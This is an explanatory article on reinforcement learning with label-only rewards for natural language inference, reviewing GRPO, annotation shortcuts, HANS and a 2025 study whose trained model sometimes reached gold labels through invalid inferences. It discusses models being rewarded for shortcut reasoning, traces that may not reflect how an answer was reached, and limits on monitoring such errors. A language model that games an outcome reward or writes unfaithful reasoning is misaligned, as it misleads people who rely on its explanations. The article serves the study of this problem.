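# Shortcut inferences and invalid reasoning in language models trained with classification rewards

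## Labels, rewards and valid inference

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers can train them to write out reasoning before they answer. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is to choose a label from a short list, the score often depends only on the label. A response that reaches the right label by bad reasoning then scores as well as one that reaches it by good reasoning, and training can strengthen either. A shortcut inference is a reasoning step whose conclusion does not follow but which leads to the right label often enough to earn reward.

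In one published case, developers faulted their model for inferring "not needed" from "optional". It is debatable whether that inference is invalid. Most of the evidence on the wider problem comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### The inference task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, settles about another, the hypothesis. Take the premise "Two sisters opened a bakery in Leeds in 2015." Each of the three standard labels fits one of these hypotheses:

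- Entailment: "Two women opened a business in Leeds."
- Neutral: "The sisters' bakery sells rye bread."
- Contradiction: "The sisters opened their bakery in 2009."

The gold label is the label that a dataset treats as correct. In the two largest early datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Given the premise, one hypothesis had to be definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*).

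That is close to but looser than a valid inference in logic, a step whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Crowd workers read as people ordinarily do, so they take both sentences to be about the same bakery and count what a speaker would normally imply. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) discusses the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Strictly, the pair is neutral, since the two could have helped each other. But the premise suggests that the help went one way, so an annotator could reasonably choose contradiction. A gold label can therefore endorse an inference that a strict reader would reject, and the disagreement over "optional" comes from this difference in standards.

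### Training with a label reward

In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on this task, and their procedure is a good example. The prompt contains a premise, a hypothesis, and instructions to think step by step between one pair of tags and then put a label between another pair. The model samples four responses to each prompt, and because sampling involves chance, the four can differ in their reasoning and labels. The reasoning before the label is called the trace.

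A program then extracts the label and compares it with the gold label. In the simplest scheme, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. This label reward, also called a classification reward, is a type of outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, whether that is a label, a number or the result of running a program. Miralles-González and colleagues kept their rewards between 0 and 1 and also used them to enforce a format in which a response had to contain some explicit reasoning before its label. Much of the appeal of label rewards is that they need no human-written explanations, so they can be used with harder datasets that have only labels.

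The rewards now have to change the model. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group, that is, with the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

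A response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

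Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this variant, known as Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and Miralles-González and colleagues adopted it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that rewards barely vary on very easy or very hard prompts, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation can make the updates unstable. Without the division, when three of the four labels in a group are right, each right response gets an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75.

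Under an outcome reward, all the tokens of a response share one advantage. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as uniform credit for every step, whatever that step contributed to the result. Training therefore reinforces the sound and unsound steps of a successful response equally. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a second model scores each reasoning step, but a label reward doesn't provide step-level scores.

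The training objective has one more part, a cost for drifting away from the starting model. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses the standard measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

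Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the trained model favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. Training maximises the reward minus this divergence times a coefficient $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Miralles-González and colleagues set it to 0.01.

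Miralles-González and colleagues expect the penalty to protect the reasoning, because a model that began to ignore its own explanation and guess from surface features of the two sentences would be penalised for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty can give some protection, but how much depends on the starting model. If that model already makes a certain invalid step often, repeating the step incurs almost no penalty. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, argue that such penalties have a more general limit. They study accepted errors, which are responses that pass an automatic check but fail the intended task. They argue that a penalty based only on the model's own probabilities and the check's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct responses.

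### Correct, valid and faithful

A response can have the right label, valid steps, and a faithful trace, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its answer. These properties are easy to confuse because a good response has all three.

Suppose the premise is "Tom is taller than Ana, and Ana is taller than Raj", and the hypothesis is "Tom is taller than Raj". The gold label is entailment. A model writes, "The premise names Tom first, so Tom is the tallest. Entailment." The label is correct, but the step is invalid because the order in which a sentence names people doesn't determine their heights. If the premise were reworded as "Raj is shorter than Ana, and Ana is shorter than Tom", the same step would make Raj the tallest.

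A second model writes: "Tom is taller than Ana and Ana is taller than Raj, so Tom is taller than Raj. Entailment." Every step is valid. But suppose the order of the names determined this model's label too, and it would have answered "entailment" whatever reasoning it had written. The trace is then valid but unfaithful, and a reader can't tell this from its wording. The first model's trace may be faithful, in which case a reader can at least see the invalid step that produced the answer.

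A label reward measures only whether the label is right. Moya and colleagues formalize this by dividing the responses that pass the check into correct ones, with total probability $p_G$, and accepted errors, with total probability $p_H$. The expected reward is $p_G + p_H$, so it stays the same however that total is divided between them. This applies to reasoning only if the task is defined so that a right label reached by an invalid step counts as an error, and someone who only wants labels may not define it that way.

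They also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record holds every prompt, response, reward and gradient. The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the check's verdicts, so it does not rule out the ordinary remedy of having someone who can judge an argument read the traces.

Reading the traces is less useful for judging faithfulness. Miralles-González and colleagues concede that their model could in theory ignore its reasoning when it picks a label. As reassurance, they cite the KL penalty and the finding that the model rarely samples a label that contradicts its explanation. But this agreement is weak evidence, because a trace written to suit a label the model was going to give anyway would also agree with that label.

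### Shortcuts in earlier classifiers

A shortcut is a cue or rule that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Natural language inference (NLI) researchers were finding shortcuts in classifiers that output only a label years before anyone trained models on their own reasoning traces. The two findings below explain why a correct label is poor evidence of valid inference.

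In 2018, two groups tested whether classifiers could choose the right label without seeing the premise. This should be impossible, since the same hypothesis can be true given one premise and false given another. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52 to 54%, compared with about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, reports a similar test on ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them, with 69% on SNLI.

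The explanation lies in how the crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a false sentence, many used a negation, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. When asked for a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose. The instructions also influenced their wording. SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment with "There are animals outdoors", for a premise about dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. They stress that an artefact does not make any single example wrong. Every label can be correct while the dataset as a whole still rewards a classifier for spotting negations.

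Full NLI models, which did receive the premise, seem to have relied on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93% on the first part of SNLI and 73% on the second, though some of that gap may exist because the second part is harder. More direct evidence comes from *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023), which counts a pattern as a shortcut only if it works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. When a model trained on MultiNLI answered "contradiction" to MultiNLI hypotheses containing "not", it was right 94.5% of the time. On ANLI, a dataset of hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) was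 55.6 points lower for hypotheses containing "not" than for the dataset overall.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced ANLI, reports that models given only the hypothesis do badly on ANLI and well on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the hypothesis alone is a poorer guide to the label in ANLI. Hypothesis-only tests remain in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts from a hypothesis-only baseline.

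McCoy and colleagues studied shortcuts that use the premise as well as the hypothesis. They suspected that NLI models were applying three rules about word order and sentence structure, each a special case of the one before, so they built HANS, a test set on which any model that follows these rules must fail.

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails... | Right label | Wrong label | MultiNLI examples for / against |
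|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 |
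| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 / 58 |

A model might pick up these rules because they give the right answer many times more often than the wrong one in MultiNLI's training data (last column).

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule succeeds and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each, or 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't score well by ruling out absurd hypotheses. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest models. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the heuristic gives the right label, but when it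 gives the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where chance is 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of example (75% and 77%), so the gap in the models' accuracy comes from the models rather than the examples.

BERT can probably tell a subject from an object, because earlier tests had found it good at grammatical agreement, which requires much the same distinction. It still scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues attribute the models' failures mostly to the training data. Their evidence is that the same four models generally did very well on HANS after being retrained on MultiNLI with 30,000 HANS-style examples added, about 8% of MultiNLI's original size. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added data, however, BERT sometimes handled those types and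 sometimes scored zero on them.

Recent models start from a much better position. Before any label training, the 7-billion-parameter model used by Miralles-González and colleagues scored 94% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 88% on the constituent part and 72% on the subsequence part, though HANS has been public since 2019 and may well have been in the model's training text. McCoy and colleagues had to infer their classifiers' rules from a pattern of errors, but when a model produces a written trace, the shortcut may appear there as an invalid step. The model may also follow the shortcut and write a valid argument that hides it.

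## A model trained on inference labels: what improved and what went wrong

Miralles-González and colleagues scored their trained models and the untrained originals on thirteen test sets. They also printed both models' traces for seven test items and said which model they thought had judged each item correctly. The trained models mostly scored higher, but on three of the seven items the trained model reached the gold label by an inference that the researchers reject.

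### The experiment

The researchers started with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. They had only a few graphics cards, so they compressed the models by storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, a step called quantization. This shrank the largest model from 62 GB to 18 GB. They then froze the compressed parameters and trained a set of added ones, called an adapter, which came to about 2% of the model's parameters. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model without compression.

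The training items came from the third round of ANLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes the dataset's collection process. An annotator receives a premise and a target label and proposes a hypothesis that might mislead a model. If the model gets the label wrong, at least one other person checks the item. Each round used stronger models than the last, and the third round added more varied premises.

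ANLI's training set has 100,459 items, according to TensorFlow's *anli* dataset listing. Miralles-González and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model over the set once before training and kept only the items it got wrong, to exclude easy items from which models learn nothing under GRPO. All three model sizes trained on this selection, so the two larger models trained on items chosen by the smallest model's mistakes, which may have affected what they learned and how quickly.

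The researchers trained each model three times with the settings given earlier, using a different random seed each time, and averaged the scores. For the compressed models, the table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy at each size and the largest model's accuracy before and after training.

| Test set | Change, 7 billion | Change, 14 billion | Change, 32 billion | Accuracy, 32 billion |
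|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 sets | +2.91 | +3.25 | +4.00 | 78.46% → 82.46% |
| ANLI, round 3 | +5.89 | +5.39 | +6.11 | 66.08% → 72.19% |
| SNLI | +9.68 | +7.06 | +5.22 | 85.02% → 90.23% |
| Counter-NLI | +10.48 | +5.08 | +3.83 | 77.44% → 81.27% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | +5.80 | +6.06 | +7.26 | 90.95% → 98.21% |
| HANS, subsequence | −1.46 | −1.81 | +1.86 | 75.97% → 77.83% |
| HANS, constituent | −2.41 | −0.33 | −3.53 | 95.96% → 92.43% |

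The average rose at every model size, and the trained 14-billion-parameter model, at 78.38%, almost matched the untrained 32-billion-parameter one. Performance also improved on datasets not used in training, such as SNLI.

Some of the improvement may only repair damage from compression. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.07% before compression. Compression lowered that average by 2.95 points, and training raised it by 2.91, almost back to the original score. Training the uncompressed model with an adapter of the same size raised its average by only 1.25 points. Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that the added parameters easily recover information lost in compression. They trained the two larger models only in compressed form, so it is unclear how much of those models' gains also came from recovering lost information.

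Their 32-billion-parameter model also beat the best published score on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets, which are built to defeat models that rely on shortcuts. They concede that the comparison is unfair, since most of the earlier systems had 355 million parameters. The older systems still score higher on SNLI and MultiNLI, which the researchers think is probably because spurious correlations help on those two datasets.

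### Mixed results on HANS

HANS is the most direct test of shortcuts. At all three sizes, training raised accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs and lowered it on constituent pairs. Each score combines the half of the pairs where the heuristic correctly predicts entailment with the half where it is wrong, so these changes alone don't show whether training weakened one shortcut and strengthened the other. A model that answers "entailment" more often will do better on the first half, even if it relies on the shortcut as much as before.

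To avoid this problem, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) measures reliance on the heuristics with the non-entailing half alone. Pooling the two halves mattered less for older classifiers, which were nearly always right on the entailing half, as *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) points out. The same may not be true of the untrained Qwen models, because on ANLI they seem to have had the opposite fault of answering "entailment" too rarely.

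The trained 32-billion-parameter model got 1.79% of the lexical-overlap pairs wrong. Even if all those errors fell on the non-entailing half, it got 96.4% of that half right, so on HANS, at least, it rarely follows the lexical-overlap shortcut. It is much less clear whether training is responsible. The untrained model's pooled score of 90.95% is compatible with anything from 82% to 100% on the non-entailing half, so that model may hardly have used the shortcut either.

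A greater readiness to answer "entailment" could explain both the gain and the loss. If the untrained model was too cautious about lexical-overlap pairs and missed real entailments such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor, so the actor advised the lawyer", answering "entailment" more often would correct many errors. If it already recognised nearly all the real entailments among the constituent pairs, the same change could only add errors there, such as inferring "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". The scores would also fit a real improvement in handling sentence structure along with an unrelated loss. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs would help to decide between these explanations.

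The constituent losses are also less regular than the lexical gains, which appear in every configuration that Miralles-González and colleagues tested. In the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, the loss tended to grow with adapter size, from 0.15 points with the smallest adapter to 5.96 with the largest, which would fit with training itself teaching the model something harmful. The compressed 7-billion model shows no such trend, and its result changes sign with the training schedule. With the same adapter size, it lost 2.41 points after 4,000 steps with a batch size of 8 and gained 2.85 after 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32. The 14-billion model's loss of 0.33 points is too small to interpret. The 32-billion model's loss of 3.53 points is harder to dismiss, although it too comes from a single schedule.

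### From neutral to entailment

Miralles-González and colleagues also compared the labels that a base model and its trained counterpart gave to the 1,200 items in ANLI's third-round test set. The labels differed on 209 items. The most common change was from neutral to entailment, with 101 cases. Another 49 went from contradiction to neutral and 44 from neutral to contradiction. Only six items changed from entailment to another label.

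Among these 209 items, the untrained model matched the gold label 66 times and the trained model 135 times. Sorting the matches by gold label shows where the advantage comes from:

| Gold label | Items in dispute | Untrained model matches | Trained model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 94 | 4 | 85 |
| Neutral | 58 | 35 | 23 |
| Contradiction | 57 | 27 | 27 |

(These are not accuracy figures for the whole test set, because they leave out every item on which the two models agreed.)

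The trained model matched the gold label on 81 more entailment items than the base model and on 12 fewer neutral items, with no net change on contradictions. Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that the base model often mistakes entailment for neutral and that training appears to address this. The counts support this conclusion in the sense that the trained model agrees with the annotators far more often.

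These results are compatible with two different kinds of learning. The trained model may have become better at finding conclusions that really follow. Or it may have learned that ANLI's annotators accept "entailment" on weaker grounds than the untrained model did, and lowered its standard accordingly. A lower standard would explain the worse result on neutral items, although a model with a better but still imperfect grasp of entailment might also label too many of them as entailment. A label reward reinforces both kinds of learning, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the traces.

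### Seven disagreements

The seven printed items are a random sample of the items that the 32-billion-parameter model and its trained counterpart labeled differently. The table gives shortened premises, and its last column shows which model Miralles-González and colleagues consider right.

| Premise → hypothesis | Gold label | Untrained | Trained | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to dyeing roses lists a dethorning tool as optional → The tool isn't needed | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment | Untrained |
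| Gregory Amenoff is an American painter → He played baseball | Contradiction | Contradiction | Neutral | Trained |
| A news report of 29 January mentions the company Gurit Holding → The company "was born Jan 29" | Contradiction | Neutral | Contradiction | Untrained |
| Rocks glasses hold 12 to 14 oz → They are a set size | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment | Trained |
| Betancourt founded the Oxygen Green Party → "It is not the dioxide Green Party" | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment | Trained |
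| Prosecutors are about to unseal a manslaughter indictment against a ferry captain → He is a suspected murderer | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment | Untrained |
| Dani, who volunteers on a suicide hotline, thinks she could help someone choose differently → Someone close to Dani thinks they could | Neutral | Neutral | Contradiction | Untrained |

The trained model wins five to two by the gold labels but loses four to three by the researchers' own judgement. The scores differ because of four items. On the optional tool, Gurit Holding and ferry captain items, the trained model gives the gold label, but the researchers reject the inference behind it. On the baseball item, they side with the trained model against the gold label.

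In the ferry captain example, the trained model's trace goes from "manslaughter is a form of unlawful killing" to the conclusion that a man facing a manslaughter indictment is a suspected murderer. This step is invalid because murder and manslaughter can both be forms of unlawful killing without being the same crime. The untrained model answered "neutral", with the explanation that murder requires intent and manslaughter generally does not. An annotator who used "murderer" loosely, for anyone who unlawfully kills, could have chosen entailment in good faith. A reward based on that label would give the trained model's answer full marks and the untrained model's more careful answer nothing for its label.

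The Gurit Holding trace has a different fault. Miralles-González and colleagues say that the trained model wrongly treats the overlap in dates as a contradiction. But in the trace, the model writes that there is no information about when the company began and that 29 January is only the date of the report. Those statements point to "neutral", yet the model answers "contradiction". As a reason to trust the traces, the researchers had said that their method rarely samples labels that contradict the explanation, but this example, one of the seven they published, comes close to having such a label.

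There is a better argument for the gold label if "Jan 29" means the day of the report. The company already had an executive committee by then, so it must have existed earlier. Perhaps the annotator had this in mind. But this argument doesn't appear in the trace, so the trained model's answer remains unsupported even if the label is defensible.

The baseball item shows that the model made unsound reasoning steps before label training. The untrained model noted that the premise doesn't mention baseball, then claimed that the hypothesis "contradicts the focus of the premise", which is the artist's career as a painter. This doesn't follow, because a painter can also play baseball, but the answer matched the gold label. The trained model correctly wrote that nothing connects the two activities and chose neutral. So training did not give the model a general habit of treating missing information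 as contradiction, even though the trained model did something similar with Gurit Holding.

In the item about Dani, the trained model's mistake led it to the wrong label. It wrote in its trace that the hypothesis clearly misattributes Dani's thought to someone close to her. But two people can have the same thought. As Miralles-González and colleagues explain, the hypothesis doesn't rule out that Dani had it, and the premise gives no information about what anyone else was thinking, so the right answer is neutral. A label reward would discourage this error whenever it turned up in training, but would encourage the error about the ferry captain.

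The researchers' verdicts are also debatable. They treat "12 to 14 oz" as a fixed specification and side with the trained model, but a range of sizes is arguably not a set size. On the dioxide party item, they admit that the untrained model's caution is logically defensible but rule against it because NLI conventionally assumes that both sentences refer to the same thing. They judge the optional tool item by a stricter, logical standard. If they applied a conventional reading there too, the trained model might win that item, making the count four to three in its favour.

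### Why the examples give no error rate

The seven inferences all come from items on which the two models disagreed, so the rejection rate of three in seven (43%) can't be used to estimate how often the trained model reasons badly overall. In the comparison described earlier, the models agreed on 991 of 1,200 items, and the sample gives no information about how often the trained model reached the right label on those items by unsound steps.

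Seven disagreements are also too few to estimate how often the trained model matches the gold label through an inference the researchers rejected. If it does so in three of seven randomly chosen disagreements, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 10% to 82%. That interval assumes the researchers' verdicts are correct, and changing a single verdict would change the share.

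The examples also don't show that training made invalid inferences more common. Showing that would require counting the invalid steps in both models' traces on a random sample of all the test items, including those where the label stayed the same. A sample of disagreements is useful for finding what kinds of change training can cause. This one shows that a model trained on labels can write an unsound argument for a gold label where the untrained model wrote a sounder one, though the ferry captain example shows this more clearly than the optional tool example.

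### Do the gains rest on shortcuts?

Miralles-González and colleagues write that their largest model improved on all but one dataset, "seemingly improving correctly and not relying on spurious correlations". They reason that a model that had only learned ANLI's quirks should not improve on test sets that other people built differently, including some designed specifically to defeat shortcuts.

Counter-NLI tests whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone, and scores on it rose at every model size. The older kind of shortcut, which uses crude cues such as the word "not", is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on all four parts of NLI Diagnostic, which cover knowledge, logic, word meaning and sentence structure.

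The largest model got worse on only one dataset, the constituent part of HANS, but that dataset tests for a shortcut. Of the smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter one lost accuracy on five of the thirteen datasets and the 14-billion-parameter one on three. Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that overfitting or limited capacity may explain the 7-billion-parameter model's drops in accuracy.

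Another difficulty is that all thirteen test sets score only labels. If the trained model had learned to accept loose inferences that annotators also accept, such as from manslaughter to murder, its scores would rise wherever annotators were similarly lenient. That improvement would carry over between datasets just as better reasoning would. Tests built against cues in the wording might not expose the problem, because it depends on how strictly the model interprets a premise and not on any particular word. The claim is reasonable for the shortcuts that those tests target, but unproven for invalid steps that happen to agree with the labels.

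No published work appears to have repeated this experiment on later models. The closest study is *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, which rewarded models for matching gold labels on a range of language tasks, including NLI. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. PPO beat ordinary training on labelled examples by an average of 6.3 points on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. This is further evidence that label rewards raise label accuracy, but it does not show whether the models' inferences were valid.

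## Does "optional" entail "not needed"?

Miralles-González and colleagues rejected three inferences that their trained model used to reach the gold label. Their objection to the inference about an optional tool is the weakest of the three, and whether it succeeds depends on what an ordinary English phrase means.

The premise is the start of a guide to making blue roses. It begins with an instruction to gather "the necessary materials", then lists what the reader "will need", including dye, water, scissors, a glass vase and a "dethorning tool (optional)". The hypothesis is "the dethorning tool isn't needed for blue roses", and the gold label is entailment.

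The untrained model chose neutral. It wrote that an optional tool "may or may not be needed" and concluded that the premise is compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The trained model chose entailment. It wrote that an optional tool is "not strictly necessary", that this "aligns with" the hypothesis, and that the premise therefore supports it.

The researchers side with the untrained model. They say "optional" implies only that the tool is not mandatory, and they call the trained model's inference from "optional" to "not needed" "logically invalid". But the trained model's first step was to "not strictly necessary", which means much the same as "not mandatory", so the researchers accept that step. They dispute only the short step from "not strictly necessary" to "isn't needed". The trained model never wrote that people leave the tool out, or that the tool is useless.

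### What follows from "optional"

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In the standard system, which Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, summarize, $OA$ means that an act $A$ is obligatory and $PA$ means that it is permitted. Negation connects the two:

$$\neg OA \leftrightarrow P\neg A \qquad\qquad \neg PA \leftrightarrow O\neg A$$

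If an act is not obligatory, you may leave it undone, and if it is not permitted, you must leave it undone. Logicians usually call an act optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden:

$$\mathrm{Optional}(A) \;\leftrightarrow\; \neg OA \wedge \neg O\neg A$$

"Optional" entails "not obligatory" because "not obligatory" is one half of this definition. The inference doesn't rely on any of the special axioms of deontic logic, so someone who rejects the standard system because of its well-known oddities still has to accept the inference. One such oddity is that "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", which many people find hard to accept.

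A craft guide doesn't impose duties, so "obligatory" has to mean "required by the procedure" here. One way to make this precise is to borrow the idea of possible worlds. As Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, explain it, something may be so if it is so in at least one possible world, and must be so if it is so in all of them. For the guide, the relevant possibilities are the different ways of following it. If the tool is optional, some of those ways include the tool and others leave it out. This gives different labels to four hypotheses that are easy to confuse:

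| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You don't have to use the tool | Entailment | At least one way of following the guide leaves it out |
| People who follow the guide don't use the tool | Neutral | The guide gives instructions and doesn't report what anyone did |
| You must not use the tool | Contradiction | At least one way of following the guide includes it |
| The tool is never useful | Neutral | A step can be optional and still make the work easier |

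The trained model's trace does not go from "optional" to "you must not use it" or "nobody uses it". If it did, the researchers' objection would be clearly right.

### Two senses of "isn't needed"

The gold label is correct if "isn't needed" means you don't have to use the tool. If it means the tool is never useful, the right label is neutral. English allows both senses. "A visa isn't needed for this trip" means you can travel without one, while "Your help isn't needed" usually means the speaker has no use for it.

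The best case for the researchers' reading is that a person may need something that no rule requires. Suppose a course handbook lists a revision class as optional. A student who missed half the lectures may still need the class to pass. So "optional" does not always entail "not needed", and the researchers are right to distinguish "not needed" from "not mandatory". The dethorning tool could be a similar case. Someone who buys roses with the thorns already stripped has no use for it, but someone with thorny stems and no gloves might need it. If "isn't needed" means that nobody needs the tool, then the guide doesn't support that claim, and the untrained model was right to write that the tool "may or may not be needed".

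The wording of this item counts against that reading. The hypothesis specifies a purpose, "for blue roses", and thorns have no obvious effect on whether the petals absorb dye. The word "optional" also appears in a list of things the reader "will need", where it most naturally marks an exception. The opening line does call all the materials necessary, but few readers would conclude that the tool is both necessary and optional. ANLI's annotators also wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so whoever wrote this one was looking for something that follows from the guide and probably meant that you can do without the tool.

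On that reading, the untrained model made the mistake. "Optional" means that you may or may not use the tool. The untrained model turned this into doubt about whether you have to use it, but if a tool is optional, you don't have to. The trained model's argument isn't especially rigorous either. Both models wrote that the premise "aligns with" the hypothesis, and the trained model went from there to "supported" without explaining why alignment was enough. But a reader can easily supply the missing reason, that you don't need a tool that isn't strictly necessary.

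### Strict entailment and the ordinary reader

Whether the step is valid also depends on what the labels are supposed to measure, which NLI researchers have argued about since 2005. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the debate. The strict definition, from formal semantics, equates entailment with valid inference, so the hypothesis must be true in every possible world where the premise is. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini thought this too strict for practical use. For the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, they proposed that a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text, drawing on common background knowledge, would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

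Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) replied that the task needed to be more precise. They wanted its designers to specify what world knowledge an inference may use and to label the kind of inference each pair involves, for example by separating entailment from conversational implicature (what a speaker suggests without strictly asserting it).

In 2006, Manning took the other side and wanted untrained annotators to label pairs as they would in everyday life, without definitions or guidelines. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk, describes the aim as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. According to Kalouli and colleagues, researchers never formally settled the question, but the builders of the large datasets have mostly preferred natural judgements to rigorous annotation.

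Korman, Mack and colleagues propose another version of the ordinary-reader standard in *Defining Textual Entailment*. They agree that strict logic is the wrong model. For example, readers infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died. Korman, Mack and colleagues count this as a textual entailment, even though the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived. But they also argue that it isn't enough for people to make an inference. On their definition, a text entails a hypothesis only if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it.

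That change matters for the item about the ferry captain, where the trained model inferred "suspected murderer" from a manslaughter indictment. Most readers might make the same inference, in which case the 2005 definition supports the gold label. Under Korman and colleagues' proposed definition, the label would still be wrong if those readers were merely overlooking the difference between manslaughter and murder.

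The optional tool is a different case. If "isn't needed" means that you don't have to use the tool, the inference passes the strict test and both ordinary-reader tests. If it means that the tool is never useful, the inference fails the strict test and does even worse with ordinary readers, who would assume that the guide's author listed the tool because it helps. The choice of standard therefore matters when someone is choosing the meaning, but once the meaning is clear, it doesn't affect whether this hypothesis follows. A strict judge might require the hypothesis to follow on every reasonable reading, whereas under an ordinary-reader standard it only has to follow on the reading people would naturally adopt.

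The choice of standard also affects how to judge a trace with several steps. Strict entailment is transitive, so if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Korman and colleagues argue that textual entailment is not transitive. A reader might accept that an optional tool isn't needed, and also that buying a tool that isn't needed is pointless. But the guide doesn't support the conclusion that buying the optional tool is pointless, since the tool might make the work much easier. Someone who checks a trace by the ordinary-reader standard therefore can't assume that a chain of acceptable steps leads to an acceptable conclusion.

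### When readers disagree

An ordinary-reader standard works best when readers agree, but often they don't. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people to place each hypothesis on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", given the premise, and found that an average score could not adequately represent the answers. If half of the readers are sure that a hypothesis follows and half are sure that it doesn't, the average wrongly suggests that they are undecided. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed that models should predict the whole distribution of answers instead.

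For ChaosNLI (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected new labels for more than 4,000 pairs from three datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. A significant number of the original majority labels differed from the new ones. On some pairs, people still disagreed widely even with many more annotators, so the disagreement doesn't simply come from asking too few people. ANLI was not one of the three datasets, so we can't infer from these results how often its gold labels would change.

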